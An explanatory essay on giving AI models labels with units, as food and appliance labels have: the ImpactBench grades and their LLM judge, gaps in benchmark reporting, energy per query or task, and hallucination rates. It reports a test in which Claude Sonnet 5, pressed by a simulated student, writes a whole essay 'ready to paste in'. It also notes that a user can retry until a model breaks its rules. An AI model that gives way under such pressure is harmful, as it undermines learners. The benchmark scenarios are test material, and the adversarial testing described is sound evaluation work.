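Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, drew on 26 benchmarks, or sets of tests, some of which already existed and some of which experts submitted. A language model drafted metrics from them and researchers revised the drafts. Each of the resulting 809 metrics describes one behaviour, which is desirable in 460 cases (encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, for example) and harmful in 349 (using pet names). The testing then has four steps:

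1. A language model writes three scenarios for each metric and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns, with hidden instructions to provoke a failure. A learner might ask the chatbot to choose between two courses, then stress in the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close.
3. GPT-5.6 Luna acts as the judge. It reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred, without being told whether the metric counts it as good or bad.
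4. Software converts the verdict into a pass or a fail. A model passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids a harmful one.

Six conversations for each of 809 metrics make 4,854 per model, or 48,540 for the ten models. The label turns the pass rates into letters on 14 lines, seven for harms avoided and seven for benefits promoted, and adds an overall grade. The paper prints nine of those lines for two of the models:

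| Line on the label | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | B- (0.71) | C+ (0.69) |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user) | B- | B |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B- | B |
| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
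| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

Sonnet has the better grade on four of these lines and Luna on three, but Luna has the better overall grade. The overall number matches the share of all 4,854 conversations that a model passed. Luna passed 74.9% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 66.3% of the tests for harmful behaviour, so

$$\frac{460 \times 0.749 + 349 \times 0.663}{809} = 0.71$$

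Archiwaranguprok and colleagues don't state which pass rate corresponds to which letter grade. Luna gets a B- for 0.71, while a sample label on the project's home page, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, shows a B+ for 0.70. The sample is probably a placeholder, since all seven of its harm lines have the same grade. By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, does state its scale, from 4.3 points for an A+ down to 0 for an F.

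### Results for ten models

On average, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The last column of the table recalculates the harm figure so that each benchmark counts equally, whatever its size:

| Model | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
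| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

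The best and worst models differ by 15.9 points on helpfulness and 38.6 points on avoiding harm. A label with only a few lines should therefore give most of them to harms, where the choice of model makes more difference.

The results also support separate lines for benefits and harms, because a single health grade would hide the gap between them. In physical health, the models passed 72.9% of the tests for desirable behaviour but only 34.9% of those for harmful behaviour. They failed the harm tests mostly by offering diagnoses or recommending medication without involving a clinician.

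Learning had the lowest pass rates of the 14 subject areas, at 45.9% for desirable and 16.3% for harmful behaviour. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it wrote the entire essay and called it "ready to paste in", although it later refused to invent citations.

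Some of these weaknesses look fixable. Pass rates for avoiding harm in social relationships ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%, so at least one developer already does well. That makes the pass rate a good line to print on a label, since publishing it could embarrass the other developers into improving.

The benchmark that tests whether models intrude on users' planning is much less useful, because all ten models failed every one of its harm tests, 420 conversations in total. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the criteria before they blame the models. Until then, the benchmark lowers every model's overall score without helping anyone choose between them.

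### Agreement between judge and experts

Since one language model decides every pass and fail, the grades are only as good as its verdicts. Nineteen outside experts gave 297 ratings of sampled conversations, covering 18 of the 809 metrics. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Two raters would often agree by luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for. With chance agreement of 50%, the value implied by the published figures, it comes to

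$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.67$$

so the judge got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the evidence behind it is thin. A majority verdict requires several experts per conversation, and only 36 conversations, all on four metrics from one benchmark, had more than one. The 83.3% probably refers to these. They also came from an earlier set of models.

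The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Two experts gave the same rating only 44.4% of the time on whether a model helps a learner work through a problem step by step, and 73.3% of the time on whether it corrects a user's false sense of intimacy with the chatbot. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as good behaviour, and a better judge wouldn't remove it. The judge was also not entirely consistent. It assessed 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of them.

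If random errors made a sixth of the verdicts wrong for every model alike, a true gap of 3 points would shrink to about 2, but the order would stay the same. Errors that favour particular models are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the ten models it judged, and it came second on both measures, behind another OpenAI model. That doesn't show favouritism, since both models may behave better than the others. Repeating the verdicts with a judge from another company would be an easy check.

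### How the weighting moves the ranking

The overall grade also depends on how much each test counts. Let $P$ be a model's pass rate for desirable behaviour, $N$ its pass rate for avoiding harm, and $w$ the weight on being helpful:

$$\text{overall score} = wP + (1 - w)N$$

The numbers on the label match a weight of 460/809, or 57%. That weight comes from the number of metrics of each kind in the suite, and there's no reason to think it reflects how much people value help over safety. A weight of 57% puts Gemini 3.7 Flash just ahead of Qwen3.8 27B, but Qwen would be ahead with any weight below 46%.

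The harm tests have the same problem. Two large benchmarks, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and a child-safety suite called KORA, supply 183 of the 349 harm metrics and so make up over half of the harm score. When each benchmark counts equally, Luna drops from second place to fourth and Sonnet rises from fourth to second.

Equal weighting creates a different distortion. One of the 25 benchmarks with harm tests has a single harm metric, so each model had only six conversations on it. Luna failed three and Sonnet failed one. Luna's two extra failures, out of 2,094 conversations, lowered its average by 1.3 points. The two models were 0.8 points apart, so those two failures determined which ranked higher.

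The largest differences hold under either method. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first at avoiding harm and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks last, however the benchmarks are weighted. But Terra's 0.2-point lead over Luna on being helpful could easily be due to which metrics the suite contains (the 95% interval runs from -1.3 to 1.7), and leaving out either KORA or the Stanford list reverses it. Aggregate ranks also hide strengths on individual benchmarks. GLM-5.2 ranks ninth on being helpful but leads one creativity benchmark with 90.6%.

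An earlier version of the suite, from MIT Media Lab, had 18 benchmarks, and the suite will keep changing as experts submit more tests. A model's grade can therefore change even if the model doesn't, just as the calorie figure on American ice cream labels changed when the serving size grew.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says that the project "imposes no single weighting". The 14 separate lines are consistent with that, but the overall grade isn't. It would be better to drop the grade. Neither the US nutrition panel nor the EU table combines fat, salt and vitamins into one score.

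### Grades without a reference quantity

Luna's B for avoiding unsafe advice is based on the share of test conversations it passed. Each lasts at most six turns, with a simulated user who is trying to make the model fail. Internal reviewers rated the pressure in 70.9% of sampled conversations as significant or extreme. Readers therefore can't treat the grade as a rate per 1,000 everyday conversations, per user or per day. MIT Media Lab warns that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

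Car crash tests have the same limitation, since they show how well a car protects people in a set collision but not how often it crashes. ImpactBench can show which chatbot performs better under pressure, but a school whose pupils have 10,000 chats a week can't use it to estimate how many of those chats will include unsafe advice.

Front-of-package food grades look similar but have a firmer basis. A Nutri-Score letter has no unit either, but producers calculate it largely from amounts per 100 grams, and shoppers can check many of those amounts in the nutrition table on the back of the package. The Cicero Institute's *U.S. FoodGrade and SNAPSmart* proposes an A-to-F grade for American food, which would also appear on packages that carry the full Nutrition Facts panel.

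MIT's website is its counterpart to the back of the package. Readers can go from a grade to the metrics behind it and then to the transcripts, which is far more evidence than a food company gives its customers. A journalist can find out why a model got a D-, but the website has no figure for ordinary use.

There is still a case for grades. Ara's *When will the AI-powered Nutriscore be available?* (2026) acknowledges Nutri-Score's many shortcomings but presents its quick visual signal as useful. In the food studies, interpretive labels also prompted more reformulation than labels with only numbers. On a model card, a grade would make the most sense as a summary of figures that have units and appear on the same card.

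### Evaluation Cards and the five-level path

ImpactBench can compare ten models because one team ran every test in the same way. Most published results come from many teams using different methods. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presented a public database that combines such results with information about the models and benchmarks.

They first had to identify what each score measures. A leaderboard might list GPT-5 with 0.994 on "MATH", which could refer to several different sets of problems. Evaluation Cards replace the short name with a path of five levels:

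| Level | Meaning | GPT-5's score of 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A published collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Only results with the same path measure the same thing. The database also links different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which would otherwise look like two products.

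The path doesn't show how anyone ran the test, so Reuel and colleagues add four indicators: whether an outsider could repeat the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. They also present information differently to different readers, which the US health-software rule doesn't do. Researchers can see the missing settings by name, and policymakers get a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

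Evaluation Cards have no letter grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness. This avoids the weighting problem but also removes much of the pressure that a bad grade would put on a developer.

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues used the database to audit public reporting. Their abstract counts 101,843 results and their main text 101,955. The figures here follow the main text, which covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

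| Finding | Value | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack a setting needed to repeat them | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks, 28 fields each |
| Results that only one party reported | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Results on which organisations differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

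The first figure is striking because, for an ordinary benchmark, the test requires only two settings, the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the maximum length of the output. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

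For tests of agents, the audit also checks for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and every result lacked both. These gaps matter for a reference quantity because an agent's score can depend on its budget, and nobody can restate the score for a standard budget if the original one is unknown.

The audit probably understates how much developers and benchmark authors disclose. It covers records that software has gathered from leaderboards, test programs and contributors, so it may miss a setting that appears only in a footnote of a long system card. For someone comparing models, though, a setting that hard to find is not much better than a missing one. The completeness figure has a similar weakness. A value of 10.7% is equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database's main source for these fields, so the typical benchmark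 probably scored low partly because the database had no description of it.

The 51.9% needs even more care because it applies to just 181 groups of scores. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% had a gap above 5%. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two laboratories each draw 100 questions from the same large pool and test a model that can answer 80% of the pool correctly. Their results will differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if neither laboratory makes a mistake. The FDA's tolerances for food, by contrast, allow for some measurement error.

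The finding about single reporters is harder to dismiss, because a disagreement can only be noticed when there are at least two reports. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Buyers therefore have the least outside confirmation for agent results, which depend on the most settings.

### Shorter templates

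Evaluation Cards need a database and software to maintain it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card that a developer could fill in by hand. It lists the types of input and output, the languages tested, capability and safety results, and any outside risk assessments. Each row gives a score with its benchmark, metric and prompting method. The card for OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, reports a score of 85.1 on school maths problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt.

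The fixed rows make it easy to see gaps that a reader might not notice in a free-form model card. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, six of the 11 capability scores have no metric, and the sections for safety results and outside assessments contain only "N.A".

STREAM is another reporting standard with a narrower scope. In the comparison by Reuel and colleagues, STREAM and EvalCards both cover part of what should accompany a result, but neither includes a format for data from individual test runs or a tool for monitoring what developers report. That may be enough for a model card, since a nutrition panel doesn't include laboratory logs either.

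### What to fix before choosing a unit

Missing settings matter because they can change scores substantially. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 36.6% of the test without web search or follow-up turns and 68.1% with both. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first of 12 models without search or follow-up turns, at 37.9%, but seventh with both, at 59.5%.

Settings can also change unintentionally. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how accurately models calculate American taxes and benefits for 100 households. To standardize answers, it required many models to reply through a software tool, which turned off extended reasoning in three Claude models. PolicyEngine has published new runs without this requirement beside the original scores and plans to change the setting for all models. Readers who saw only the original scores would not have known that some models had used extended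 reasoning while others had it turned off.

Before a model card states any result per query, per task or per 1,000 tokens, it therefore has to fix:

1. the exact version of the model, with its reasoning effort;
2. the test, down to the split and the scoring rule;
3. the prompt, the tools, and the number of turns and attempts;
4. the limit on tokens, time or money;
5. the judge, including its version if it is a language model;
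6. the weights, if the figure combines several tests.

A model's version belongs on the list because models change faster than recipes. PolicyBench dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna to September 2026, so three of the ten models on MIT's label already had successors when the label launched in October.

Disclosing these settings helps readers interpret each result, but results from different settings still aren't comparable. Suppose one model gives harmful advice in 2% of six-turn conversations with a hostile user, and another does so in 1% of its answers to single, friendly questions. Restating both per 1,000 conversations gives 20 and 10, but the second model could still be more dangerous. To make results comparable, a standards body would have to name one default setup for each field, much as the FDA relies on official laboratory methods, and let developers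 add results from other setups beside it.

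## Energy labels: 100 washing cycles and 1,000 AI queries

Energy is probably the easiest property of a model to state per unit, because a meter can measure it in an agreed unit, the watt-hour (Wh). The European Union's appliance labels are a closer precedent than its food labels, because an appliance's energy use, like a model's, depends on what its owner does with it. The labels therefore state the energy used for a fixed amount of use, which is 100 cycles of one set programme for washing machines and 1,000 hours for lamps and televisions.

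### One programme for every washing machine

A lamp draws almost constant power, so a 9-watt lamp uses 9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 1,000 hours whoever owns it. A washing machine's consumption varies with the temperature, the programme and the load. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2014* (2019) therefore makes every manufacturer test the "eco 40-60" programme, which washes normally soiled cottons marked for 40 °C or 60 °C together. For all but the smallest machines, the manufacturer runs it with a full, a half and a quarter load and combines the results:

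$$E = A\,E_{\text{full}} + B\,E_{\text{half}} + C\,E_{\text{quarter}}$$

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the machine's capacity. This is how they apply to an 8-kilogram machine with invented energy figures:

| Load | Energy per cycle | Energy per kilogram | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 0.80 kWh | 0.10 kWh | 0.379 |
| 4 kg | 0.50 kWh | 0.125 kWh | 0.271 |
| 2 kg | 0.30 kWh | 0.15 kWh | 0.350 |

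The weighted average is 0.544 kWh per cycle, so the label shows 54 kWh per 100 cycles. Because the regulation requires a whole number, a per-cycle label would show 1 kWh both for this machine and for one that used twice as much.

The weights are based on an assumption about how people use their machines. A full load counts for 50% of the result in a 5-kilogram machine but only 30% in a 10-kilogram one, presumably because people rarely fill a large drum.

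The label also has a letter from A to G, based on how the machine's weighted energy use compares with a standard amount for its capacity. Unlike the overall grade on MIT's AI label, the letter has a published scale and appears beside a figure in kilowatt-hours. Manufacturers must also measure how well the machine washes and rinses during the same test, which would show if it saved energy by leaving clothes dirty.

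The label is better for comparing two machines than for predicting an electricity bill, because real use can still differ a lot from the test. With the machine above, a household that always washes full loads would use 80 kWh in 100 cycles. One that always washes 2 kilograms would use 30 kWh, but 50% more energy per kilogram of laundry. The label doesn't cover short, hot programmes, and manufacturers have more reason to improve the tested programme than the others. The regulation required the Commission to review by December 2025 whether people were choosing more efficient programmes, which suggests that lawmakers didn't expect everyone to use the eco programme.

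### What counts as the same work

Environmental accountants attribute a footprint to a unit of useful work, which they call the functional unit. On the washing-machine label it is a cycle, but it could instead be a kilogram of clean laundry, and the choice can change which machine looks better. Per 100 cycles, a hypothetical 5-kilogram machine that uses 45 kWh looks better than the larger machine, which uses 54. But the label's weighting implies an average load of 3.5 kilograms in the small machine and 4.8 in the large one, so per 100 kilograms of laundry, the small machine uses about 13 kWh and the large one about 11.

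Candidate units for AI include a token, a prompt and a finished task. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) sorted 134 published estimates of AI energy use by functional unit and by measurement boundary, meaning the equipment whose energy the estimate includes. Even after adjustment to a common boundary, the estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The five that described the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial deployment, ranged only from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

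That agreement is encouraging, although OpenAI's chief executive published one of the five figures without giving a method. Much of the public dispute about AI's energy use seems to come from comparing different models doing different work.

### The published figures

The AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, is the nearest thing to an appliance label for models. It runs each model on fixed tasks using the same type of graphics processor (GPU), Nvidia's H100, and reports the GPU energy used per 1,000 queries. It also rates each model from one to five stars within its class.

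On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, a model's energy use depends heavily on the task. The small model gemma-3-4b-pt uses 34 Wh per 1,000 queries in the text-generation class and 11,811 Wh in the reasoning class, about 343 times as much, presumably because it writes far longer outputs there. It has four stars for text generation and one for reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), reasoning models in the project's December 2025 results used 30 times more energy on average than models without reasoning or with it switched off.

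The stars are less dependable than the watt-hours. In the text-generation class, Microsoft's phi-4 has one star at 28.74 Wh, while gemma-3-4b-pt has four stars at 34.39 Wh. The phi-4 result dates from February 2025 and the gemma result from December, so the scale probably changed in between.

Google measured its own service instead of a laboratory setup. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them for 0.06, and idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead such as cooling for 0.02 each. The total excludes training, users' devices and the external network. Counting only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres lowers the figure to 0.10 Wh.

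Elsworth and colleagues also criticise the AI Energy Score for processing one query at a time. Commercial services process many together, which uses less energy per query, although Michigan Engineering (2026) notes that larger batches take longer to run. Such choices can greatly change the result. For the open model Llama 3.1 70B, Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between two measuring approaches, at roughly 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Google has an interest in a method that suits its efficient data centres, but a fixed test with a batch of one does resemble testing a washing machine with a nearly empty drum.

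The French developer Mistral AI chose a response of stated length as its unit, and reports 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, excluding users' devices. MultiLingual's *Mistral Releases First Full Lifecycle Analysis of a Language Model* adds a third figure, 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent for mineral depletion, and notes that all three include hardware manufacturing. Two environmental consultancies reviewed the study, according to a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI.

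| Source | Functional unit | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score, gemma-3-4b-pt | 1,000 text-generation queries | GPUs | 34 Wh |
| The same model | 1,000 reasoning queries | GPUs | 11,811 Wh |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | Servers, idle machines, data-centre overhead | 0.24 Wh |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Average ChatGPT query | Not stated | 0.34 Wh |
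| Mistral AI | 400-token response | Life cycle, including hardware manufacture | 1.14 g CO₂e, 45 ml water |

No two of these developers' figures can be compared directly. Mistral doesn't publish its energy use per response, and readers can't calculate it from the carbon figure without knowing how clean the electricity was. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, about 170 times less than Mistral, but counts only the water that cools its data centres. Dividing the gemma result by 1,000 gives 0.034 Wh per query, about a seventh of Gemini's figure, but the gemma result is for a much smaller model and leaves out the energy used by most of the equipment.

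The figures for AI queries also go out of date quickly, whereas a washing machine's figure stays roughly the same for as long as the machine is on sale. Google's median fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so a card published a year earlier would have shown about 8 Wh.

### The median and the heavy users

Google reports a median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and vary a lot over time. Elsworth and colleagues argue that these prompts would affect a mean too much for it to describe a typical user's impact. That is a fair reason, but a median doesn't reflect how much energy the heavy prompts use.

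Suppose that of every 100 prompts, 60 go to a light model that uses 0.24 Wh each, 35 to a larger model at 1 Wh, and 5 to a reasoning model at 20 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh. The mean is

$$\frac{60 \times 0.24 + 35 \times 1 + 5 \times 20}{100} = 1.49 \text{ Wh}$$

The five reasoning prompts use two-thirds of the energy. If their consumption doubled, the mean would rise to 2.49 Wh and the median would stay the same. Estimating the service's total electricity use requires the mean, since the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

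Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt, which is the published 0.24 Wh. If Google moved ordinary questions to a smaller model, this figure could drop sharply even if no model had become more efficient, and some of the 33-fold fall may have happened that way.

A card could avoid the problem by printing the mean beside the median, or by adding a figure for a heavy prompt. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh, about 100 times OpenAI's average, for a GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning effort, 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens.

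### Cheaper per token, dearer per task

Energy per 1,000 tokens looks like a natural counterpart to nutrients per 100 grams, but it favours models that write a lot. Take two invented models that attempt the same set of tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per 1,000 tokens | 0.8 Wh | 0.4 Wh |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Energy per attempt | 1.2 Wh | 2.4 Wh |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 80% |
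| Energy per successful task | 1.33 Wh | 3.0 Wh |

Model B uses half as much energy per token but more than twice as much per successful task. Most of the gap comes from its longer answers, which double the energy per attempt, and its lower success rate accounts for the rest. The ranking reverses as it did for olive oil and the soft drink, with answer length in place of portion size. Unlike a portion, which the eater chooses, answer length depends largely on the model.

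Tokens also differ in how much energy they take. Bahi's database includes one analyst's estimates of 1,950 Wh per million tokens written, 390 per million tokens read for the first time and 39 per million read again from a cache (stored results of earlier processing). A chat that reads 500 new tokens and writes 500 would use 1.17 Wh. A coding agent that rereads 5 million cached tokens and writes 50,000 would use about 290 Wh, or 250 times as much. But the agent would use only 0.058 Wh per 1,000 tokens, a twentieth of the chat's figure, because rereading cached tokens takes little energy and lowers the average, much as added water lowers the per-100 g figures on a tin of soup.

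Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, propose dividing by results instead. They add up the energy of every attempt at every task, including the failures, and divide the total by the number of tasks that pass a defined check:

$$\text{energy per successful goal} = \frac{\text{energy per submitted goal}}{\text{success rate}}$$

In one run, an agent solved a logic problem on its third attempt after 21 calls to the model. The run used 487 joules (0.14 Wh), but a per-call report would show only about 23 joules. Failed attempts used about as much energy as successful ones, and energy per call barely changed with the number of retries, so a per-call figure doesn't show how much energy the retries added.

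Panigrahy and colleagues ranked models by energy use and found that changing the denominator from submitted goals to successful goals changed the top model in 6 of 14 rankings. They also distinguish completed tasks from successful ones. On one test of tool use, Granite 8B finished all 30 tasks but got none of them right, so its energy per completed task looks reasonable while its energy per successful task is undefined.

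Counting successful answers is the AI equivalent of checking that the laundry is clean. The AI Energy Score's leaderboard lists energy, stars and test dates but not whether the answers were correct, so a model could earn a good rating by stopping before it solves the task. The drawback of counting successes is that someone has to define success, which is simple for arithmetic but harder for a request to improve an essay.

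### Agents and the missing standard load

Bahi's typical values are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer and 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent. An illustrative day with 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, a long document, two images and one agent task uses 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it. A model card that gave only the energy of a chat answer would leave out most of that day's consumption.

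The agent figure is also the least certain. It comes from one analyst's usage logs, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and depends heavily on the energy used to reread cached text, which no developer discloses. Two estimates for a longer coding session are 41 and 600 Wh. The reasoning figure isn't much more certain, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

Direct measurements exist mainly for smaller models that people run themselves. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a failed coding task on a local agent wasted 3.0 Wh and a failed web question 0.35 Wh. The coding figure is a fiftieth of Bahi's 150 Wh for a delegated task, but it was measured on a small model running on a consumer device. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared ways of organising software agents on 15 combinations of task and hardware. Using no agent took the least energy in 11 of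 them, and using several agents together did not take the least energy in any.

A standard programme for agents would need a standard load, which is hard to define. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that people's ratings of a coding task's difficulty only weakly match the number of tokens agents use on it, and that agents also predict their own token use poorly. A half load of washing weighs half as much as a full one, but nobody can yet describe a "half-difficult" coding task that would take an agent about half the energy. Reporting several tasks separately would be safer than reporting one.

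### Energy and the four conditions

Energy meets the first condition, proportionality, as long as the task stays the same. A thousand identical queries use about a thousand times the energy of one if the servers are equally busy. Energy is not proportional to the number of tokens, because there are different kinds of token and computation per token grows with the length of the text. Similarity between samples also holds only within a fixed task, as the two Gemma results show.

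There is no agreed measuring method yet, but this looks like the easiest gap to close. The main disputes are about which equipment to count and how busy it should be, and a regulator could settle both by setting a rule. Converting old figures afterwards is less reliable. Bahi multiplies chip-only figures by 1.72 to estimate the whole system's energy use, but doing the same to Google's narrower figure of 0.10 Wh gives 0.17 Wh instead of the measured 0.24 Wh. Benchmarks are starting to cover heavier uses, and ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) added reasoning problems and newer chips to its leaderboard in February.

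The last condition, knowledge of typical use, mostly fails for agents because users don't see the agents' calls and hidden reasoning. A figure per finished task would help because users can count tasks.

Energy per 1,000 runs of a prescribed task meets the conditions well enough for a label, provided the label also gives the success rate. Energy per token and energy per average prompt don't.

### Plans for a European AI energy label

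The European Commission has consulted companies on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* reports that the answers will also help it design a possible AI energy and emissions label. But according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act.

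Even the Act's existing duty to document energy consumption is in dispute. A member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, that the Commission's code of practice seems to exempt developers in some circumstances. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and announced the result in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

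Holt (2026) reports in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water* that a separate EU proposal from September 2026 would introduce a sustainability label for data centres. The label may show which buildings waste electricity, but two models running in the same building would share it, even if one used 100 times as much energy per task.

Even without a label law, the Commission could use its existing power under the AI Act to adopt binding measurement methods. It could prescribe the tasks, the measurement boundary and the success check, as it does for washing machines. But under the current documentation form, only regulators would receive the results, whereas shoppers can read a washing machine's consumption on the front of the machine.

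## Failure rates: errors per use and per repeated attempt

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes and summaries for hospitals. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination here is an incorrect or misleading output.

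Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that advertising them may have broken its deceptive trade practices law. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate, and told Healthcare Dive that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The settlement didn't establish the true rate, so the California Department of Justice went further than Texas when it later wrote that the developer had made "false claims".

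Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what the metrics in its advertising mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The terms last five years, although the company told HIPAA Journal that the state can lift them after one. Requiring only one of the two is a weakness, because a hospital needs to know both what a rate counts and whether it is accurate. Food law requires a common definition of each nutrient and lets the regulator test the food.

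### Per 100,000 what?

"Less than 1 per 100,000" doesn't state what there are 100,000 of. The number of failures to expect is

$$\text{expected failures} = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of occasions and $p$ is the failure rate per occasion. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* mentions that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If a summary contains 20 sentences and 300 words (both invented), the advertised limit allows very different numbers of severe errors in those 5.4 million summaries:

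| If the rate is per 100,000 | Occasions in 5.4 million summaries | Severe errors at the advertised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 5.4 million | 54 |
| Sentences | 108 million | 1,080 |
| Words | 1.62 billion | 16,200 |

A reader could plausibly take the rate as per sentence, which would allow one severe error in every 5,000 summaries. A model label would have to name the unit for the same reason that a food label gives the serving in grams.

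The multiplication is valid even if failures come in clusters. Suppose a software fault ruins 50 summaries in one afternoon and the next year passes without an error. The average is correct for the whole period, though it would have misled anyone who used the software that afternoon. A hospital can therefore use $N \times p$ to estimate how many errors its staff will have to correct in a year, if its patients and notes resemble those in the test.

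### One try and a hundred tries

Some users need to know whether a failure will happen at all. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of failing and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten independent attempts and 63% over a hundred. This matters most for safety, because someone who wants a model to break its rules can ask again after each refusal and needs to succeed only once.

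The formula can be badly wrong when some prompts are more likely to fail than others. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A label would show 10 failures per 1,000 uses for both. If a user repeats one randomly chosen prompt 100 times, the first model has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second has only a 1% chance, because repeating a prompt never changes whether it fails.

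Real models probably fall somewhere between. The table adds a third model, which fails 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the others. It shows the share of prompts on which each model would be expected to fail at least once:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Fails 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
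| Always fails on 1% of prompts | 1% | 1% | 1% |

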